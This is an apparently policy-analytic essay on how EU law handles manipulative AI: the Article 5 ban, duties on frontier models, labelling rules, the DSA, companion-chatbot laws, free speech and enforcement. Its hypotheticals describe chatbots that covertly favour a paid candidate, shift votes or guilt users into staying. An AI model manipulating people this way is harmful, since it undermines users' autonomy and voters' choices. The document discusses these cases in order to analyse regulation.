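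The last case is a chatbot that unintentionally gives the wrong dose of a medicine. According to the Commission, such false statements may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health or elections. The same error could therefore be allowed under the ban in a general assistant but might breach it in a hospital's patient service. The error may harm the patient more than most deliberate manipulation would, but the ban targets techniques of influence, and product safety law is better suited to errors.

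### What the ban misses and the duty on models covers

None of these cases involves an election, where the ban is weakest. If a widely used chatbot changed 1% of its users' votes, it would be hard to show that the chatbot had appreciably impaired the average person's judgement. The European Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, and describes significant harm in terms of health and money. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant harm.

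The ban is poorly suited to influence that has only a small effect on each person but a large effect on the country. An authority could still argue that the ban applies, because the Commission mentions broader harm to society and treats elections as a sensitive context. The duty on providers of the most advanced models fits this kind of influence much better, because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation expressly refers to large populations.

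| | Ban in Article 5(1)(a) | Duty on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems, whatever the capability of the model inside | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers | The model's provider |
| What authorities examine | A technique and the harm it is likely to do | What the model can do and how the provider limits the risk |
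| When it applies | Once someone sells or uses the system | During development and after release |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

If criminals use an old open-weight model to cheat pensioners out of their savings, only the ban applies. A new frontier model that proves extremely persuasive in tests falls under the duty alone if nobody has built a manipulative product with it. The ban can also apply before anyone is harmed, since it covers the sale of a system that is reasonably likely to cause harm. But it applies only to a particular system that uses a particular technique, while the duty is based on a model's general ability.

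A campaign that uses an old model to shift many voters slightly may fall outside both. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising covers part of this gap. It requires advertisers to get explicit consent before using personal data to target people online, and to disclose their targeting methods, including any use of AI. The regulation was written for advertisements, so it is less clear whether it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

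### Design duties and labels

The European Commission encourages companies to avoid breaching the ban on manipulation by explaining what their systems do, giving users control and following good industry practice. These measures change how a product influences people, and documenting them gives a company a better defence. They do much less to stop a company that intends to manipulate its users.

As Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*, EU media law forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications on television and video services. Article 5 prohibits a hidden frame in an AI app only if it is likely to cause significant harm, but the media law has no such test, so the same frame in a television advertisement is illegal even if it influences nobody.

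Labels act on what people know about the source. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that most of the duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although the July amendments postponed some of them. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* sets out the four groups of duties:

- Systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI.
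- Systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark their output as artificial.
- People must learn when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data.
- Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

Deepfakes made before that date don't need labels. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the duty to label texts applies only where no human has exercised editorial control. That exception could be large, since a campaign can have a person approve each text before publication. By the end of July, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

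### Do labels reduce persuasion?

A label on a deepfake gives viewers good reason to disbelieve the video, because it means the event shown didn't happen. Labeling a chatbot shows only that a machine produced the argument, which could still be a good one. This fits the experiment on conspiracy beliefs, in which the model was no less persuasive to people who thought it was an AI.

Krook argues that labels do little about emotional attachment. He cites a study in which some people still thought a chatbot was human after it had identified itself as a chatbot. He also writes that labels may deepen people's trust in a system. The experiment on conspiracy beliefs showed no sign of this, but it measured only one conversation, and Krook is mainly worried about relationships that last for months.

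Suspecting a motive seems to protect people better than knowing they are talking to an AI, yet Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot's operator to reveal who wrote its instructions or what they want users to do. If a political party secretly paid the operator to make the chatbot favour its candidate, the label "You are talking to an AI" would still be enough. A duty to name the sponsor would be more useful to voters, if the sponsor obeyed it.

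Labels also help prevent fraud by chatbots that pretend to be a relative, and a missing label can help an authority prove deception. The European Commission accepts that a labelled deepfake or chatbot can still distort people's behaviour enough to fall under the ban.

### Platforms and companion chatbots

Platforms have duties covering interface design and the spread of content. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, often called dark patterns, such as a cancel button that is nearly impossible to find. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this rule applies only where data protection law doesn't. Very large platforms must also assess how their recommendation software, advertising and moderation affect systemic risks, including the risk that outsiders manipulate the service with fake accounts. Platforms can slow the spread of a manipulative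 post, but they can't see conversations on chatbots run by others.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act sometimes cover different stages of the same harm. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the example of sexual deepfakes. The AI Act now bans the tools that make them, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to limit their spread.

Some laws regulate how companion chatbots interact with users. California's 2025 law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required similar protocols since November 2025, along with regular reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a person. These laws are far easier to apply than Article 5 because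 they don't depend on whether a technique impaired anyone's judgement. However, they don't address most manipulation. For example, a chatbot could give every required reminder and still make users feel guilty about leaving.

China's draft rules of December 2025 deal with that more directly. They would ban emotional manipulation, require a reminder after two hours, and make services that offer emotional companionship provide an easy way to exit without obstructing users who want to leave. An inspector could check the heartbroken chatbot just by trying to log off. However, the same regulator also controls what chatbots may say about politics, and it could easily label unwelcome opinions "manipulation".

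### The objection from free expression

Democracies face a milder form of that problem. Nearly all political speech tries to change behaviour, and much of it appeals to fear or pity, so a vague rule lets officials punish arguments they dislike. Cautious companies might also make their chatbots avoid contested subjects, which would deprive users of information they want.

The European Commission tries to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, but it describes persuasion too favourably, in terms of openness, accurate information and "aligning interests and benefits for both parties". Much legitimate persuasion doesn't align anybody's interests. A charity's chatbot that tells a sad, true story to raise money gains at the donor's expense, and so does a trade union's chatbot that talks workers into a strike that costs them a month's pay.

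The requirement of significant harm is the charity's main protection, since a £10 donation falls far short of it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the original harm requirement as a loophole. They suggested that legislators consider something like the Canadian privacy rule, which is based on what a reasonable person would find appropriate. Such a rule would cover more manipulation, but speakers would find it harder to predict what the law allows. That trade-off may be worthwhile for commercial products, but the harm requirement seems safer for political speech, even though it leaves elections poorly protected.

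American courts are stricter about limits on speech. In Kohls v. Bonta (2024), a case brought by a maker of parody videos, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. A general ban like Article 5(1)(a) would face the same challenge wherever it applied to political speech. Rules on break reminders and suicide protocols are less vulnerable to that challenge because they mostly regulate how a product works.

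### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the bans since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. OpenAI's ChatGPT would therefore go to the AI Office, but a start-up's companion app built on an OpenAI model would go to a national authority, which may have less experience with such products.

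There seems to be no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet. Regulators have penalised related conduct under older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no adequate age checks. That December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the site's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. In both cases the regulator could prove the breach from the company's design choices and records, without having to show that the product had impaired anyone's judgement.
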